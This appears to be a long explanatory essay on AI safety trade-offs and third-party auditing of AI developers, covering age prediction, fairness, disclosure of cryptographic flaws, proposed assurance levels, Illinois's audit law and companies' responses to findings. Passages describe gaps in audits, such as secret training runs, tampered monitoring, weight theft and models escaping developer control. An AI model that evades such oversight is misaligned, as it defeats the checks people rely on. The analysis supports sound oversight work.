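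An adult wrongly classified as a teenager by the software can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits the loss of privacy but doesn't remove it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults stuck in teen mode objected to handing over more personal information to correct someone else's mistake.

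OpenAI's own pages give no accuracy figures for its age-prediction system. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, about 12 million would miss the extra protection. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

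The 12% figure covers only minors misjudged as adults. OpenAI could lower it by treating more uncertain cases as minors, but that would restrict more adults. If there were 800 million adult users and the software misjudged 5% of them, 40 million people would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age. The rule "default to the safer experience" is incomplete without a cut-off for how unsure the software must be before the default applies. That cut-off determines how the company weighs a teenager's safety against an adult's freedom, so an auditor should ask for both error rates at the chosen cut-off and at several others.

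### Safety against fairness

Safety and fairness often do not conflict, because a system's failure for one group is itself the harm. For example, eight of the ten emergencies the symptom chatbot misses each month involve people writing in a second language. Its miss rate is 8% for them and about 0.2% for everyone else. Improving its understanding of their messages would make it both safer and fairer.

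Safety conflicts with fairness when someone treats equal error rates as the goal. The company could equalise the miss rates by making the chatbot worse for everyone else. At 8% for both groups, it would miss 80 emergencies a month instead of ten, and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and a test that measured only the gap between groups would give it a perfect score.

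The company could instead make the chatbot more cautious with second-language writers. Suppose this cut their missed emergencies from eight to one but raised their needless hospital visits from 5% to 15%. If these writers make up a tenth of the users without an emergency, there would be 990 more needless visits, or about 141 for each missed emergency prevented. The group would be safer but would get more false alarms than other users. A rule requiring equal rates of both errors across groups would forbid this change, even if second-language writers wanted it.

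Equality is also harder to define when groups face different risks. Suppose 5% of older users have an emergency but only 0.5% of younger ones do, and the chatbot has the same sensitivity (99%) and specificity (95%) for both. About half of the older people it sends to hospital will have an emergency, compared with about one in 11 of the younger ones. That might seem unfair to younger users, who make more wasted trips for each useful one. But without a better way of telling cases apart, making the advice equally reliable for both groups would mean sending fewer young people to hospital and missing more of their emergencies.

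A safety audit should therefore limit the miss rate in every group rather than the difference between groups. The present chatbot would fail the 99% criterion if it were applied to each group separately, and the developer could not meet that criterion by making detection worse for the better-served groups. The auditor should still report differences in false alarms so that the people affected can object.

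Such checks reduce users' privacy, because the company has to know who belongs to which group. It might infer from a message that someone is writing in a second language, but it would usually have to ask about race or disability. A company that refuses to collect this information protects its users' privacy but can't find out whether its product is failing some of them.

### Safety against transparency

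On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

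The case for secrecy is that someone who knew the method could read or forge protected messages before other people had replaced the weak algorithms. The companies also recommended moving to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. People can do this without knowing which algorithms are weak. The companies brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

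Withholding details made it harder for the public to judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), one US government notice on 2 December found no immediate and widespread threat, while another called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if attacks were possible but difficult. Without the details, outsiders couldn't tell whether the notices disagreed or only differed in emphasis.

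The companies' main claims differ in how far outsiders can check them:

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses exist | The US government referred to the discoveries publicly, but independent cryptographers can't test them |
| The threat is not immediate | Almost nothing without the methods and the names of the algorithms |
| NIST's new standards are unaffected | The standards and their mathematics are public, but nobody outside can try the new attacks on them |
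| The companies will move to the new standards by mid-2027 | Anyone can see which encryption a public website uses, but not what a company uses internally |
| Access to the findings is restricted | Nothing, unless the companies admit an independent auditor |

The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it also limits the case for keeping them secret. If others will soon find the same flaws, withholding them provides only a short delay. An organisation with thousands of old systems would use that time better if it knew which to replace first.

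Temporary secrecy was still the safer choice because publication can't be undone and the recommended remedy was already available. But the statement sets no date or condition for publishing the details. The companies could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings now, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. When the details came out, anyone could use it to confirm that they matched what the companies had known in December 2026. In the meantime, a small group of independent cryptographers could examine the work in confidence and report whether the threat is as limited as the companies believe.

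### How people rank the principles

Developers who put safety first have some public support. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups to choose the five most important of 12 values. The groups were a representative sample of Americans (516 people), online workers who had probably helped to train AI models (607), and AI practitioners (140), not counting inattentive participants. The researchers used the word "safety" because pilot participants had not understood "non-maleficence".

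In the representative sample of the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most of the values as less important than the public did. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Jakesch and colleagues recruited most of the practitioners through an open call on Twitter.

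Participants then decided what developers should do when two values conflict in a particular product. All three groups tended to put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. Most people also put privacy ahead of fairness, which would make it harder to collect the data needed to find failures in small groups. They disagreed most about whether fairness or performance should come first. Across the groups, people favoured performance in a medical system and fairness in a bank loan system, perhaps because a less accurate diagnosis can injure the patient.

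A person's group and background, together with the product in question, explained only about 4% of the variation in choices between safety and autonomy, and 3% in choices between safety and transparency. Black respondents were somewhat more likely to favour safety over autonomy, and women to favour it over transparency. But these differences are too small for a company to find out what its users want simply by putting more women or more older people on a panel.

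The survey did not ask people to choose between safety and privacy, or between safety and fairness, so its results don't settle whether a chatbot should alert a suicidal user's family. Even for safety and autonomy, a general preference doesn't show how much of one people would give up for the other. Someone who ranks safety first might accept one mistaken alert for each justified one, but not 50. Jakesch and colleagues warn that opinion research can inform ethical reasoning but can't replace it.

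The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few participants would have had the intimate conversations with an AI system that now raise these conflicts. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a later interview study of practitioners who work on AI agents, examined the reasoning behind their priorities, which a multiple-choice survey can't reveal. Interviews are better for learning why developers make a trade-off than for measuring how many would make it.

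### Trade-offs that leave no record

Altman's statement on teenagers is a good example of an open trade-off because readers can see which principle took priority and dispute the result. The team that assessed Copenhagen's emergency-call software did something similar when it reported finding no justification for the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

Many other choices are harder to see. The training method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* scores replies to harmless prompts with two AI models, one that encourages helpful answers and one that discourages refusals, and averages the scores. Averaging is a reasonable starting point, but it gives the two scores equal weight, and a different weighting might produce a model that refuses more or less often. Users of the finished model would have no way of knowing how the scores were weighted.

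Policies can also obscure how a company chooses between principles. Cheon and colleagues found that OpenAI's safety notice allows reports to police only for imminent danger to others, while its later privacy policy lets the company share information with governments to protect property. None of the six companies explained whether its broad sharing rules or its narrower safety notices took priority. Until a company does, its staff have to settle the conflict case by case.

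An auditor can bring such choices into the open by asking for a short written record of each one. For alerts about suicide risk, the symptom chatbot company might write:

- *Decision*: We alert a contact whom the user has chosen, and only after a nurse has read the conversation.
- *Expected effect*: Each month we expect 171 justified alerts and about 100 mistaken ones. Nurses will read 998 conversations from people who are not in crisis.
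- *Rejected alternative*: Automatic alerts would reach nine more people in crisis but would also send about 900 more mistaken messages.
- *Responsibility*: The medical director made this decision after consulting patients, and will review it in three months.

If the nurses turn out to be sending 400 mistaken alerts a month, the auditor can show that the company's reason for the decision no longer holds.

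## Who carries out audits and what their findings change

A written record of a trade-off helps an auditor only if the company hands it over. In most AI audits, the company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what the auditor may see. Each of these powers limits what readers can conclude from a safety finding. New laws and pledges restrict these powers a little, mainly for the largest developers and the most extreme risks.

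### What auditors get to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits for the developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- *Black-box* access lets an auditor send messages to a system and read its replies.
- *Gray-box* access also reveals some of its workings, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers.
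- *White-box* access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, usually for a few weeks at most and sometimes for only days. Strict limits on the number of messages slow them down, and developers sometimes update a model in the middle of a test. Some providers switch to a weaker model without telling anyone when demand is high.

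Suppose an auditor tests a symptom chatbot's main model and correctly reports that it misses 1% of emergencies. At busy times, the company sends 300 of each month's 1,000 emergencies to a cheaper model that misses 4%. The service therefore misses 19 emergencies a month (7 + 12), almost twice the 10 expected from the reported rate. To discover this, the auditor would need the company's logs or a way to check that users reach the model that was tested.

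Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction errors* for cases where an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. A developer's public model may be safe while an internal model with wider permissions is not. A company may also protect its product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could copy them and run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. AstraZeneca's auditors had the reverse problem because they studied the organisation but tested no models.

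### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors usually have less access than internal ones, but their conclusions can have more influence. A report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, finds that verification by a credible outsider with little stake in the result can motivate a company to act (CDT, 2025).

A company that chooses its auditors can get a misleading result even if all of them are honest. Suppose the symptom chatbot misses 1.5% of emergencies, and an auditor passes it if it misses no more than three in a random sample of 300. It has about a 34% chance of passing. If the company commissions three such tests and publishes only the best result, it has about a 71% chance of getting a pass to publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. They also suggest that auditors register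 their plans before testing, which would reveal the two unpublished tests if the register were public.

Even if a contract forbids any link between an auditor's fee and the result, the auditor may soften a finding to win the next contract or keep access to the next model. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI auditors would find it hard to stay under such a limit because the field has very few clients.

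Frontier AI has few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating its safety. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, had between 21 and 50 staff. Many assessors are small enough to risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

Some assessors avoid the problem by relying less on official access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety organisation Redwood wrote that being cut off by developers would be "by no means an existential threat". An assessor in that position can publish harsh findings freely but usually has less information to base them on.

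Another solution is to have someone other than the developer pay for audits. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have money at stake when they judged a developer's risks. Brundage and colleagues also find this promising but don't recommend a payment model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They also mention a regulator-run fund and an industry levy.

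Insurance would work best for harms that lead to claims. If a man dies at home after getting the symptom chatbot's advice to wait, his family may never learn of that advice or file a claim, so the insurer would have little reason to look for such deaths. A regulator that collected a levy and assigned the auditors would not depend on claims, though it would need enough expertise to choose them well.

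### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a finding deserves. The level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

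| Level and rough cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor assumes | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system, through black-box tests with safety filters on and off, plus some internal information | The company's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and gaps between paperwork and practice |
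| AAL-2, moderate: several months, $1 million or more | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving anyone | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
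| AAL-4, very high: continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Entirely new ways to cheat, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, only a few recent assessments had reached AAL-1.

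They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026. To rule out secret training runs, auditors have to account for how a company uses all its computing power, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Auditors also need to study a model's internals without being able to leak them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried one system for this, but only on small models that the public didn't use.

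The organisational obstacles are as serious. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and there are too few auditors to follow every developer for years. AAL-4 also requires chips that can prove which programs they ran, and probably government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

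The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that the cryptographic weakness AAL-4 could miss is real. Tamper-evident logs built for auditors should therefore use the newer post-quantum standards.

### What laws and pledges require

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual third-party audits, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110–0 in the Illinois House and 52–5 in the Senate.

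The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the rules on it. The main conditions are:

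- *Independence.* Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.
- *Access.* The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, without redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying.
- *Report.* The auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
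- *Publication.* The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.
- *Penalties.* A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The access rule is a clear improvement on voluntary evaluation, where developers can refuse to share internal documents. The independence rule is weaker, because an auditor could still earn most of its income from one developer's fees. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have an audit, and about what an AAL-2 audit would cost.

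A larger weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves, so one with lenient thresholds could pass every year.

In California, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two further Californian laws and one from Virginia, all enacted in 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors. None of these three laws requires developers to be audited.

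The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
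2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that staff fix the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and producing no findings for years.

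| Measure | Effect on audits | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | In effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Binds large frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | No yearly audit | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Binds frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Standards for auditors | 1 January 2027 by default | Binds a state agency |
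| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors | 1 January 2027 by default | Binds auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study of licensing | 1 July 2026 by default, with a bill possible in early 2027 | Binds a commission |
| White House accord | External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

The default dates are those on which each state's new laws normally take effect, and particular duties may start later.

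A developer can't easily use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to follow federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A voluntary promise with no date for completing an audit would probably not qualify.

### Which harms these audits cover

The Illinois law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things:

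- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The symptom chatbot's missed emergencies fall outside both this definition and OpenAI's because they happen one at a time. Even a faulty update that led to 60 deaths in a single day would probably fall outside this definition, because bad medical advice is not on its list.

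Mascellino reports that the accord covers similar risks, namely cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems. Non-maleficence covers far more than these risks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine unintended errors that hurt users, as well as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Their proposal is therefore closer to the ethical principle than any of the new audit duties.

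CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow audit can also do harm if people mistake it for a broad one. For example, a hospital might read that an independent auditor had approved a language model's safety and wrongly assume that someone had checked the model's medical advice.

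The best argument for a narrow scope is that society can't learn from a catastrophe by trial and error. If the symptom chatbot misses too many heart attacks, doctors may notice and the company can correct it, but nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and discrimination, deal with many everyday harms. With only a few hundred specialists available, a state has good reason to send them where the worst outcomes are possible.

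Cost is another reason. Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups that can't afford even a limited audit might decide not to launch their products. The small chatbot company could hardly pay $300,000 a year.

These arguments make a convincing case for which audits governments should require first, but they don't show that a model that passes those audits is safe in the ordinary sense. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in every report which risks they left out and why. Buyers could then learn from a catastrophic-risk audit report that nobody had tested the model's medical advice.

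### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from talking to staff, but those conversations can be contested, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it fired broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

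The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

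Whoever is right, the dismissals could make audits less informative. Interviews are one of the main differences between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and auditors learn little from them if staff believe they could be fired for a frank answer. The Illinois law would give only partial protection. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to particular colleagues, but it doesn't list outside evaluators or auditors among the recipients. Companies and auditors could reduce the risk to staff by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may discuss.

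### Whether companies act on findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, is the most direct evidence on what happens after outsiders report a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the material in stages:

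1. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding. This could be a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. They found no such response to 154 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

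The study measures what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. A company might fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it or admitting fault. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Evaluators may also report problems privately before a release, and any that the developer fixes then may never appear in a public report. The 86% is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm a fix, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore what evaluators tell them.

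*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) predicted that even a company's own test results would change its safeguards and release decisions very little in practice. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests is a clear exception. It also shows the advantage of internal findings, which reach people who can stop a release.

External findings have had mixed effects. California's regulator could bar Waymo's cars from freeways within days because it had the legal power. Many healthcare organisations kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model despite its poor published results. Spain changed VioGén after Eticas's audit, though the audit may not have been the reason. These few cases suggest that the power to act on a finding matters at least as much as the finding's quality.

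A fix doesn't prove that harm fell, either. Suppose an audit of the symptom chatbot costs $300,000 and finds that it misses eight emergencies a month among people who write in a second language. If the company improves how the chatbot processes their messages and the number falls to four, the audit prevents 48 missed emergencies in a year. If one in ten of those would have been fatal, the audit saves about five lives at roughly $60,000 each. The audit would cost the same but save no lives if the company only filed the report.

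Nobody has measured such an effect for AI audits. A health ministry that bought chatbots for 20 regions could measure it by first auditing the chatbots in ten randomly chosen regions, then comparing the number of missed emergencies there with the number in the other ten a year later.

### Whether audits become a formality

The history of financial auditing gives critics good reason to be suspicious of AI audits. Brundage and colleagues describe how competition for clients led to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial crisis. The Transparency Coalition, which supports AI audits, responds that auditors stake their reputations on their work, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of Enron, a fraudulent energy company.

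The example also works against the argument, because the threat to Andersen's reputation didn't stop it from approving Enron's accounts. Reputation is likely to be an even weaker deterrent for AI auditors. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its auditor, but if a patient dies after bad advice from a chatbot, people may never connect the death with the auditor who approved the chatbot.

After Enron, the US government created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also report evidence from finance that audits improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. Illinois will require lead auditors to do this.

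The Illinois law requires an audit and makes the report public, but it doesn't order the developer to fix what the auditor finds unless the problem is itself a violation. Under the White House accord, the internal team and the board committee must see that problems are fixed, but a company can leave the accord without penalty. The Belfer Center's researchers conclude that AI needs formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those for food, drugs and transport.

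*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the more radical criticism that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because companies may continue until someone else shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which states that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. On this view, even an excellent audit is a formality if a company may release its model whenever the auditor finds nothing.

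This criticism is fair for short black-box tests, whose auditors can report only that they found no evidence of danger. It applies less to audits in which the developer must present an assurance case and the auditor checks its evidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2. But even rejecting the case would change nothing unless someone could stop the release, and neither Illinois nor the accord gives the auditor that power.

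As the buyer, the health ministry could choose the chatbot's auditor and write the consequences of a failed audit into its contract with the company. If the auditor found a miss rate above 1% for any group, the company would have 60 days to correct it. The auditor would then test the chatbot on new cases, and the ministry would suspend the service if the chatbot failed again.

The first Illinois reports, due after the audit requirement begins in 2028, will be harder to interpret. If every developer passes, they may all have complied, or their auditors may have been lenient. The state could find out which by paying a second auditor to repeat a few of the audits without seeing the original results.
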